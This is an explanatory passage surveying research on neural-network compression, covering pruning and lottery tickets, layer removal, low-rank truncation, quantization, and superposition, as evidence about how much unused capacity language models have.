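Resetting the remaining weights to their values from slightly later in training solved the problem. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that ResNet-50 loses accuracy after losing only 30 percent of its weights if the rest return to their initial values. If they instead return to their values after 6 of 90 passes through the data, pruning can remove 80 percent without loss of accuracy. Frankle's doctoral thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, therefore restated the finding as one about networks "from an early point in training".

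Frankle and colleagues linked this to how stable training is. They trained two copies of a network from the same point, with the data in different orders, and averaged their weights in various proportions. They called the network stable if the averages performed about as well as the copies. Heavily pruned networks matched the full network only when they were stable in this sense. In large networks, that stability appeared some way into training.

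Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, found that large pruned networks can be reset to their initial weights if the training method is stable. Their experiments support the idea that a winning ticket mostly relearns a solution in the same region as the full network's. They conclude that iterative magnitude pruning could not have found the tickets without first training the full network.

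The experiments also show that some networks can lose many weights before it matters which ones are deleted. In VGG-16, an image classifier with 14.7 million weights, Frankle and colleagues could delete weights at random until 16.8 percent remained, and the network still trained to full accuracy. In the much smaller ResNet-20, random deletion worked only while at least 80 percent remained. When they selected the weights carefully and rewound the remaining ones to their values from early in training, the limits fell to 1.2 percent for VGG-16 and 13.4 percent for ResNet-20.

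### Why training may need weights that it later leaves idle

Frankle and Carbin also suggested that training finds a small network that happens to have good starting weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. They called this explanation an untested conjecture. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, published in May 2026, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner accept the hypothesis about winning tickets but reject this explanation. They collected more than 30 quotations from papers and teaching materials that repeat it, some treating it as established.

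Martinelli and colleagues tested whether starting weights that let a small network train successfully still do so when the network has an extra neuron. They used a network with four hidden neurons to generate data and trained others of the same size to imitate it. Starting weights that led to a perfect imitation counted as winning tickets. They then added one neuron with random starting weights to each winning ticket and trained all five neurons together. Only about 65 percent of these runs succeeded.

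In a second experiment, they took winning tickets for classifying photographs and restored some of the deleted connections, with starting values chosen to oppose the ticket's first training step. The networks were less accurate after training. This shows that the rest of a network can reduce a ticket's accuracy, but not how often it does, because the values were chosen to do harm.

Under the lottery picture, extra neurons should also make failure far rarer. A layer of eight neurons contains 70 different groups of four. If each group failed 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them failed would be 0.9⁷⁰, about 0.06 percent. In the experiments, the failure rate fell far more slowly as neurons were added than this kind of calculation predicts. The groups are not independent, because they share neurons and because each neuron's training signal depends on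 the output of the whole network.

Martinelli and colleagues propose an explanation based on what they call escape dimensions. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so it can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse. If one neuron splits into two identical copies that divide its outgoing weight between them, like the twin neurons in the first section, the network still computes the same function. But the copies can move apart, and some of these movements usually lower the loss, which gives training a way out of the minimum. Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000 that, in a simple class of networks, adding a neuron turns local minima into points that generally have such a way out, and later work extended the result to deeper networks.

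In one demonstration, Martinelli and colleagues trained a network with three hidden neurons to imitate a network with four, and it got stuck. They then returned to its initial weights, split one neuron in two, and trained it again. Progress slowed at almost the same loss, but the two copies separated and the network then matched the four-neuron network.

On this account, a network may need a neuron to find a good solution during training but not afterward. So even if 80 percent of a trained network's weights can be deleted, it doesn't follow that someone could have trained it with a fifth of the weights. The theory's assumptions and the demonstrations come mostly from small networks, and training can still get stuck at some points that have a way out, because they are so flat. The account is better supported than the lottery conjecture, but nobody has shown how much of a large language model's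 size it explains.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws* that a few weighted neurons can replace many similar ones in a very wide layer while preserving how the network learns. The number of neurons required grows roughly as (log d)ᵐ, where d is the original width and m is the number of weights attached to each neuron. This is a large reduction if m is small, but with d = 1,000,000 and m = 10 the expression is about 250 billion (ignoring constant factors), far more than the original width. Neurons in language models usually have thousands of weights each, so we can infer little from the theorem about how far those models could shrink.

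### Removing whole layers

A transformer layer adds its output to the list of numbers it receives, then passes the sum on. If the addition is small, the next layer might work almost as well without it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this idea to choose which blocks of consecutive layers to remove. For each block of a given length, they measured the angle between the lists entering and leaving it, averaged over sample texts. They removed the block with the smallest angle and connected the layers on either side. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text to repair the damage. Both amounts are less than 0.02 percent of Llama 2's original training text.

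Llama-2-70B has 80 layers. It kept most of its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, until roughly 40 to 50 percent of those layers were deleted, and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35 percent for Mistral 7B, 25 percent for Phi-2 and 20 percent for the Qwen models. The layers that changed their input least were usually deep in the network, though not at the very end.

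Other measures showed damage much earlier. The loss on ordinary text rose steadily as more layers were removed, even after healing. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell as soon as any layers were removed. The length of the answers probably didn't cause the drop on GSM8K, because MMLU scores held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning first. Gromov and colleagues suggested that shallow layers store much of the knowledge, while deep layers matter more for reasoning.

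Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, found that part of the damage to reasoning came from how the layers were chosen. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3-8B, each time picking the layer whose removal least reduced accuracy on the task's training questions. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75 percent after they removed 22 percent of the layers, and GSM8K scores hardly changed after the first two removals. This weakens the claim that reasoning needs every layer, though the model was smaller than the one in the original experiment.

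The angle between a layer's input and output can be a misleading guide to the layer's importance because later layers may amplify a small change. Layer 16 of a model called OLMo barely alters its input, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66 percent across ten datasets. A layer's importance also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of the same model cut accuracy by about 41 percent on mathematics and 1 percent on code. In Mistral, removing layer 23 raised accuracy on mathematics by about 25 percent and lowered it on code by about 6 percent.

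### What healing puts back

Hinostroza and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which layers to delete when the model is fine-tuned afterward. Their scores range from 0, the level of random guessing, to 100, a perfect result.

| Layers removed | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by angle | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | nearly as good |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

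When 25 percent of the layers were removed, it hardly mattered which ones. The random result is an average over five draws, which together would be expected to include about three quarters of all the layers at least once. Those layers cannot all have been idle. The network can probably function with fewer layers after some retraining, whichever ones are removed. At 50 percent, the choice mattered a great deal, and even the best method left the model badly damaged.

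The fine-tuning may also have taught the models the tasks. The intact model's accuracies on the eight benchmarks average about 55 on the same scale, lower than the scores of models that had lost a quarter of their layers and were then fine-tuned. Hinostroza and colleagues also used the test scores to pick the best result from up to ten passes, which makes every method look somewhat better. A fair test of what the missing layers contributed would include the intact model with the same fine-tuning.

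Gromov and colleagues had better grounds for treating healing as repair, because they used general web text for it. They also tried removing the deepest layers except the last, without measuring angles. This did much worse than their main method before healing and about as well afterward. They concluded that healing mainly fixes the mismatch where the two remaining parts of the network meet.

Some repairs retrain only a small part of the pruned network. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) replaces and trains only the final classification layer of pruned image models. One model kept a median of 98 percent of its accuracy across 12 datasets after losing 40 of its 80 sublayers (the attention and neuron parts of each layer). The rest of the network could not relearn anything, so this is stronger evidence that the missing parts contributed little to those tasks. The paper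 conjectures that a small model trained to imitate a much larger one has little redundancy left, because nearly every layer carries information it needs.

In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, published in October 2026, Su, Xiang and colleagues grouped the layers of four language models in pairs and tested every way of removing up to six pairs (four in the largest model). Including a finer search on one model, they tested about 53,000 pruned models, each with and without a repair. The repair is a linear formula, fitted to sample text, that approximates the effect of a run of missing layers. They merged it into the layer just before the gap, so the model gains no weights.

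Between three and five pairs in each model were critical, meaning that removing any one of them more than doubled the perplexity. Among the others, removing two nearby pairs together did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, so one-at-a-time tests underestimate what these layers do together. For larger removals without repair, it worked best to spread the gaps through the network. With repair, it was usually best to remove one long block, sometimes with a short second gap, because one formula could replace a whole run of layers. The best layers to remove may therefore depend on the procedure used.

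Even the best choice of layers to delete raised perplexity substantially. The intact Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 13.7 on the test text. With 8 of its 32 layers deleted, the lowest possible perplexity was 33.6 without retraining and 22.2 with it. With 12 deleted, it was 84.2 without retraining and 35.1 with it. The test text was short, at about 4,000 tokens, but the differences are large. By this measure the model was using those layers, and no method of choosing them could have avoided the damage, although longer retraining might undo more of it.

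### What the test scores miss

Removing layers that look unimportant on ordinary text can damage specialized abilities. When Hinostroza and colleagues used general web text to choose which quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers to remove, its MMLU score fell from 65.1 to 28.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. When they chose the same number of layers using a mixture of questions from all eight benchmarks, the score was 58.0 percent.

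Benchmark scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the ability they are meant to measure. Su and colleagues report BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, separately from their other tests because pruning changes how readily a model answers yes, which alone can move the score by 20 points or more. Wang and Bagci's results suggest that a pruned model can also lose many rare facts and still have a good average score.

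Memorized passages offer a more direct test of what seemingly redundant parts contain. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) gave every attention head in GPT-2-XL an on-off switch, then froze the weights and trained only the switches. The training penalized each head left on, and also penalized predicting Wikipedia text less well than the intact model. It turned off 729 of the 1,200 heads, and perplexity on separate Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16, so those heads were redundant by the usual standard.

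The researchers then gave the model the first 32 tokens of passages it had memorized and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly. The intact model reproduced 5,540 passages and the pruned one 473, a fall of 91.5 percent. The number also fell sharply in two other models. Switches trained on a different benchmark turned off a different set of heads, but they also sharply reduced the number of passages reproduced. The memorized passages therefore seem to depend on many heads, including heads the model does not need for predicting ordinary text.

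Turning off 729 heads at random reduced the number of memorized passages even further, to 330, but raised perplexity to 146.8. Careful selection preserved ordinary prediction, at least on the benchmark used to choose the heads. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not test each pruned model's general performance on any other benchmark, so the improvement in perplexity may not extend to other text.

The count of memorized passages also exaggerates how much information is gone. A single wrong token makes a passage count as lost, and a model that gets each token right 95 percent of the time would complete 32 in a row only about 19 percent of the time. Longer prompts or other ways of sampling the output might still recover some of the text. The heads helped reproduce the passages, but the experiment does not show that the model stored them only there.

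## What low-rank and low-precision compression reveal

Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones, while quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Language models tolerate quantization much better. The limits of both methods depend on the model's training.

### Rank and truncation

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. A matrix with d rows, d columns and rank r equals the product of a d-by-r matrix and an r-by-d matrix. These two factors contain 2dr numbers in total instead of d², so they save space only if r is less than d/2. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, and so do its two factors at rank 2,048. At rank 1,638, the factors contain 20 percent fewer numbers than the original but lose 60 percent of its directions.

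Engineers usually reduce the rank with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the matrix as a sum of d simple parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along one direction. Truncation keeps the r parts with the largest singular values. The resulting matrix has the smallest sum of squared differences from the original weights of any rank-r matrix, and that sum equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

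A small change in the weights can still cause a large change in the output. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10 and 1. Dropping the component with singular value 1 removes about 1 percent of the matrix's squared size. But if typical inputs measure 1 along the first component's input direction and 50 along the second's, the components contribute 10 and 50 to the output, so truncation removes the larger contribution. Better methods therefore rescale the matrix by the size of its typical inputs before truncating it, much as Wanda does when it scores individual weights.

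In *Zero Sum SVD*, Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on LLaMA-30B, keeping 80 percent of the numbers in its main matrices. Plain truncation raised the model's perplexity from 4.1 to 946. Their method, which rescales the matrices and estimates how each part affects the loss, raised it only to 4.8.

Even that figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the method used text from the same collection as the test to choose what to keep. The smaller LLaMA-7B's perplexity rose by 19 percent on that collection and by 46 percent on general web text.

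### How far language models can be truncated

In *LowRankArena*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five published methods under the same conditions, without retraining the models afterward. The table gives the best perplexity and the best accuracy that any of the five achieved, so the two figures in a row may come from different methods. Perplexity is measured on web text, and accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 36 percent.

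| Model | Numbers kept | Rank of a square matrix | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | all | d | 7.2 | 64.9% |
| | 80% | 0.4d | 10.9 | 60.9% |
| | 60% | 0.3d | 23.4 | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | all | d | 9.1 | 71.6% |
| | 80% | 0.4d | 17.7 | 59.0% |
| | 60% | 0.3d | 51.8 | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | all | d | 11.8 | 70.4% |
| | 80% | 0.4d | 20.5 | 64.1% |
| | 60% | 0.3d | 55.7 | 46.9% |

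Low-rank compression that cut Llama-3.1-8B's parameters by a fifth nearly doubled its perplexity, raising its average loss by about 0.66. After the same reduction, Qwen3-8B kept most of its multiple-choice accuracy, but its score on a set of mathematics questions fell from 73 percent to at most 46 percent. Low-rank compression had no clear advantage over pruning whole structures such as neurons. With 60 percent of its parameters kept, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 35 under one pruning method and 52 under the best low-rank method.

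The two newer models, which were trained on far more text, lost more than LLaMA-1-7B. This would make sense if longer training leaves less unused capacity, but the models also differ in design.

These figures overstate the unavoidable damage, because methods are still improving. Much of the recent progress comes from choosing a different rank for each matrix. Abbasi and colleagues' method removes more directions from the matrices that determine which tokens attention heads attend to, and fewer from the feedforward layers. In *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026) gained up to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy by predicting how errors in each layer affect the whole model.

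### What the small singular values contain

*SMoA* (2026) describes pretrained weight matrices as close to full rank, with a long tail of singular values. In a low-rank matrix, the singular values drop to almost zero after the first few. Activations, the numbers that pass through the network, are often much closer to low-rank than the weights are, which is why compression methods that account for typical inputs do so much better than plain truncation.

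Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested whether the smallest singular values are useful. They divided the singular values of each matrix in Pythia, a language model with 410 million weights, into tenths by size, then set one tenth at a time to zero in all matrices of one type. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. But in the matrices that lead into and out of the ordinary neurons, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

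They also found matrices whose singular values looked almost as they would if the weights were still random. A further experiment suggests that a network can still need such matrices. Staats and colleagues trained one small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and another with all its layers trained. They then removed singular values from those two layers in each network until only a fifth of their total size remained. The fully trained network kept an accuracy of about 50 percent, while the accuracy of the one with random layers fell to chance. Its later layers had learned to work with the outputs of those particular random weights, so the network depended on the weights even though training had never changed them.

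However, a high rank does not prove that the task requires so many directions, because ordinary training is not designed to minimize their number. *SLORR* (2026) compares language models with 135 million parameters trained with and without a penalty that favors low rank. Plain truncation to 60 percent of the parameters raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 20.0 to 746. A model trained with the penalty started slightly worse, at 20.8, but rose only to 31.8. Truncating a finished model therefore measures how compact its particular solution is, and a much more compact solution may exist.

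### Low-rank changes to a full-rank model

Fine-tuning often needs only a low-rank change to the weights, even though the weights themselves have nearly full rank. LoRA, the method behind the adapters that Tan and colleagues filled with random tokens, relies on this. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many as W.

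In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines tested when this works as well as adjusting all the weights. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each. On two collections of example answers, high-rank adapters learned as quickly as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters learned as quickly at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. The adapters also had to cover the layers of ordinary neurons, because adapting only the attention heads gave worse results even with a similar number of trained weights.

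In reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems and training rewards correct answers, a rank-1 adapter was enough. Schulman and colleagues attribute this to how little information the rewards provide, at most about 1 bit for each answer marked right or wrong. With 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems, that is at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights.

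The way training computes updates also favors low rank. Abbasi and colleagues explain that each token changes a matrix by the product of two lists of numbers, one for the input and one for the error, and that this product has rank 1. The sum over many tokens could have a high rank, but inputs and errors are often similar from token to token, so a few directions account for much of the total.

None of this shows that the original model had unused capacity. A low-rank change can be described with few numbers, but it usually alters every weight in the matrix, including weights the model already uses, and we can't tell from its rank alone whether the old behavior survives. For example, a matrix that copies its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, to its two outputs already uses both directions. Changing the first output to x₁ + 0.1x₂ is a rank-1 change, but it alters the output for every earlier input in which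 x₂ is not zero.

The bit count supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning may need few numbers because it adds little information, often by making the model use abilities it already has. Even a model with no unused capacity could need only a small change. An adapter that remains separate, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment, also adds its own storage rather than using spare capacity in the original weights.

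A low-rank change can be sufficient without being what ordinary fine-tuning produces. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different singular values and directions.

Staats and colleagues provide more direct evidence that fine-tuning uses directions that mattered little before. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT, an older language model, and then fine-tuned it to answer yes-or-no questions, its accuracy hardly changed. When they fine-tuned the model first and removed the same tenth afterward, accuracy fell sharply. These directions seem to have been available for the new task, but the experiment measured only that task, so it does not show what else BERT lost. Fine-tuning may also have repaired some of the earlier damage.

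### Rounding weights to a few bits

Quantization usually works on small groups of weights. Each group has a scale, which sets the distance between the allowed values, and each weight has a short code that selects one of those values. 4 bits give 16 codes. If the allowed values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.2. Removing a bit halves the number of codes, so covering the same range with 3 bits roughly doubles the step and the typical error.

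Rounding usually does much less damage than truncation for the same reduction in size. Abbasi and colleagues compressed the main matrices of LLaMA-7B to 40 percent of their size in two ways. Truncation alone raised perplexity from 5.7 to 45.2. Truncating to 80 percent and storing the resulting numbers with 8 bits instead of 16 raised it only to 6.7. Practically all of the second increase came from the truncation, not from halving the number of bits.

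Developers now release large models with most of their weights stored in 4 bits. *In search of wasted bits* (Finn) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as well as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.6, which use 4 bits for the groups of weights that are active on only some tokens. The scaling factors stored with the weights add 0.25 to 0.5 bits per weight, for a total of about 4.25 to 4.5 bits. That is fairly close to the 2 to 3.6 bits of information per weight that small models stored in tests with invented facts and random tokens.

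Developers trained these models partly with the rounding included, which lets the weights adapt to it, rather than removing three quarters of the bits only after training. Nvidia used a 4-bit format throughout Nemotron-3-Super's pretraining. Finn found that the sizes of the weights in 4-bit models follow a different distribution from those in 8-bit and 16-bit models, which suggests that the weights do adapt.

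Finn also measured how much of the 16-bit format ordinary models use. Each number has one bit for its sign, eight for its rough size and seven for its remaining digits. Most weights are similar in size, so the eight size bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information. A 16-bit weight therefore carries about 10.6 bits of information, so a program could shrink the file by a third and still recover every weight exactly.

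However, the 10.6 bits are what it takes to reproduce the weights exactly, and only part of that information helps the model predict text. The final digits of the weights look random and cannot be compressed, but rounding most of them away changes the model little. A file of random starting weights would also be hard to compress, even though the network had learned nothing.

### Rounding damage and the length of training

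Two studies from November 2024 found that rounding does more damage to models trained on more text. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded them. The increase in loss followed the formula

damage = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits per weight, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since a and b came out similar, the damage depends mainly on tokens per parameter. With enough training text, the extra damage from rounding outweighs the benefit of more training, so a model that will later be rounded can end up worse for having trained longer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, which makes any disturbance more harmful.

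*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) fits a similar formula to more than 1,500 rounded copies of Pythia models. The copies come from different points in training, up to 206 billion tokens, and the models have 160 million to 12 billion weights. In this case,

damage = 0.017 × D^0.53 / (N^0.23 × P^5.50).

Training on ten times as much text makes the damage from rounding about 3.4 times as large, and rounding to 3 bits instead of 4 makes it nearly 5 times as large. The table shows how many training tokens it takes before rounding raises the loss by 0.2, as predicted by the study. An increase of 0.2 lowers the probability that the model typically gives the correct token by 18 percent.

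| Weights in the model | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.1 billion | 109 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| 7 billion | 2.6 billion | 304 billion | 4.5 trillion |
| 70 billion | 7.1 billion | 1.0 trillion | 17.3 trillion |
| 405 billion | 15 billion | 2.6 trillion | 48.5 trillion |

The study proposes measuring how thoroughly a model has been trained by how much its performance drops when its weights are rounded. If the model loses almost no performance, it has probably not yet used the finer digits of its weights. But the 4-bit figures are extrapolated far beyond the 206 billion tokens in the data.

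The formulas also differ on how the damage changes with model size. If a developer multiplies both the number of weights and the amount of training text by ten, the damage stays roughly the same under Kumar and colleagues' formula but doubles under the Pythia study's. The formulas therefore support different conclusions about whether large models have more unused capacity than small ones trained on the same amount of text per weight.

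A larger problem is that both studies may have mixed up the effect of the amount of training with the effect of how training ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end so that the weights can settle. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) separated the two effects by rounding the weights of hundreds of saved versions of open models, with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. One of these models, SmolLM3, has 3 billion weights and was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from rounding rose early in training, stayed fairly steady for most of that period, and rose sharply only when the learning rate fell.

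They also trained a model with 160 million weights and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. Rounding did similar damage at every length. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with the original learning-rate schedule, the damage grew with the amount of text. When they kept the learning rate constant for longer, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight model and did not grow in the 160-million-weight one.

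Models trained with higher learning rates also degraded less when rounded than others with a similar loss before rounding. So did models made by averaging the weights of several versions. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues link these results to curvature, the quantity that Optimal Brain Damage uses to choose which weights to delete. When the learning rate falls, the loss curves more steeply around the final weights, so a rounding error of a given size raises the loss more.

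This weakens the claim that heavily trained models necessarily have less unused capacity. Training length still had some effect in the smallest model, and the trillion-token runs did not vary it independently of other factors. But rounding can degrade two models by different amounts even if they predict text equally well, so the damage it causes is a poor measure of how much information a model has stored.

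### Writing facts into the rounding gaps

Many different weights round to the same code. In the example above, every value between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, used this freedom to teach models new facts without changing their 4-bit files. They call the range of values that share a code a cell, and they train each weight to move only within its cell:

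new weight = stored value + M × tanh(u)

Here M is at most the distance from the stored value to the nearest edge of the cell, and training adjusts u. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the weight cannot leave the cell. In the main version of the method, the values of u come from a low-rank matrix, as in LoRA.

The method wrote 83 to 99 percent of a set of real facts into published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models. Liu and colleagues had checked that the facts were not already in six of the versions, but they did not check the three largest. When they rounded the updated weights again, every weight covered by the method returned to its original code. The models could also combine facts from separate sentences to answer questions that the training text did not answer directly.

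The 4-bit file cannot contain the new facts, because it is identical before and after training. The facts are in a separate update that the model adds to the stored values when it runs, and rounding the weights again erases them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn when each weight can move only slightly, but not that a 4-bit file has unused bits.

The gaps originally held some useful detail. Almost all of the original 16-bit weights lie inside the same cells as their rounded versions, and in one test, replacing the rounded values with the original weights lowered perplexity on a separate set of passages from 28.5 to 26.0. Rounding had discarded this detail, and the new facts took up part of the space where it had been. But random movements within the cells of up to a quarter of the available distance did little harm, raising perplexity on a different text only from 11.34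 to 11.39.

When Liu and colleagues wrote one set of facts after another into a model, each update used up a roughly constant fraction of the remaining room, so the amount each update could add fell geometrically. If each update stores two thirds as much as the previous one, for example, even an endless series stores only three times as much as the first. From their measurements on a model with 1.7 billion weights, they estimated that the total stored could reach at most 2.3 to 3.4 times the first set. At least one published model departed from this pattern and absorbed more per unit of remaining room as the series went on.

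The limit also depends on the training method. With 1,000 to 10,000 facts, the updates used only about 1 percent of the available space, and Liu and colleagues concluded that training was the limiting factor at that scale. Replacing the low-rank matrix with a full one let the model absorb 2.4 to 3.5 times as much, with a similar loss in its other abilities.

Later facts also displaced earlier ones. After five further updates, a model retained only 19 percent of what it had learned from the first set. Mixing some of the old material into each new round raised this to 85 percent. Rounding the updated weights to a new 4-bit file restored room for new facts, but this changed some of the codes. Liu and colleagues combined both measures in six successive updates to a model with 8 billion weights, rounding after every second update. At the end, recall of each earlier set was at least 93 percent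 of its initial level, but recall of newly taught facts had fallen from 76 percent for the first set to 38 percent for the last.

The models also lost some of their original abilities. Over six updates, scores on three general benchmarks fell by 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points, and the score on HellaSwag, the common-sense test from the layer-removal experiments, fell by 13.7, with 8.2 points of that drop coming with the first update. If spare capacity means room that a model can use without getting worse, much of the room inside the cells is not spare, even though every weight still rounded to the same code.

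## Superposition and the cost of adding one more feature

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. If every feature already overlaps with others, there is no empty place for a new one. This could explain why new material can damage old abilities in a network that can still learn, as happened when researchers wrote facts into the rounding gaps.

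### Features as directions

For each token, a layer with n neurons outputs n numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". According to the usual hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in this space. The layer's output is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites as evidence the well-known result that, when words are represented as lists of numbers, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

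A later layer can read a feature's strength by multiplying the output by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. The same calculation on two directions of length 1 gives their overlap, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The overlap is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Perpendicular features do not affect each other's readings, but if two features overlap, each reading picks up part of the other feature. This error is called interference.

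A space with n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, like the three edges that meet in the corner of a room, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A standard argument shows that one can choose at least e^(nε²/4) directions so that no two overlap by more than ε. In 4,096 dimensions, that guarantees 28,000 directions with overlaps below 0.1, and 6 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps below 0.2.

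Small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. Suppose 300 features with random directions are active in 4,096 dimensions, each with strength 1. Their effects on the reading of another feature partly cancel, leaving a typical error of √(300/4,096), or 0.27. If those effects all had the same sign, the error would be about 4.7, far more than the feature's own strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (September 2026), describes a general result of this kind. For one fixed linear readout to recover every combination of k active features, the width must grow almost as fast as k². For a fixed k, though, the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the width.

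### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent five features. The most even arrangement is a pentagon, with neighboring directions 72 degrees apart. Each feature has an overlap of 0.309 with each of its two neighbors and −0.809 with each of the other two. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the readings of the five features are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309.

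The activation function can remove these errors. The ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Subtracting a constant before applying it also removes the small positive errors, and making the directions longer compensates for what the subtraction takes from the correct reading. With directions of length 1.203 and a constant of 0.447, the readings are:

| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
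|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is active, at full strength. When features 1 and 3 are active together, both disappear from the readings and feature 2 appears instead. If each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 2.3 percent of inputs, compared with 81 percent if each is active half the time. Superposition therefore works best for sparse (rarely active) features.

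### What training does with too many features

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find such arrangements by themselves. The input is a list x of m numbers, each standing for one feature. Each number is zero with a set probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to n numbers, with n smaller than m, and then tries to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

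Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction of one feature, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. The loss is the squared error on each feature multiplied by that feature's importance, a number the researchers chose.

With five features and two neurons, the number of features the network represented depended on their sparsity. When all the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it represented the four most important ones as two pairs of opposite directions and still left out the fifth. At 90 percent, the directions of all five formed a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had neurons.

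Representing another feature reduces the error on that feature but causes interference with others. Shi and colleagues calculate this tradeoff for two features and one neuron. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p. If the network represents one feature and always outputs zero for the other, the average squared error is p. If it gives them opposite directions, a ReLU readout is wrong only when both are active, and the average error is 2p². For features active on 1 percent of inputs, sharing the neuron reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

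Features that are too rare or unimportant get no direction. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon, each active 5 percent of the time, and made one rarer. The other four gradually moved into its space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched abruptly to two pairs of opposite directions, with none for the rare feature.

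How much a feature interferes with others also depends on which features usually appear with it. The toy networks represented features that always occurred together in perpendicular directions, where possible, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. An extra feature can therefore cause little interference if its direction overlaps mainly with those of features that are absent whenever it is active.

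### Fractions of a dimension

In Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, the capacity of a feature is the fraction of a dimension that it takes up. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, including its length, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

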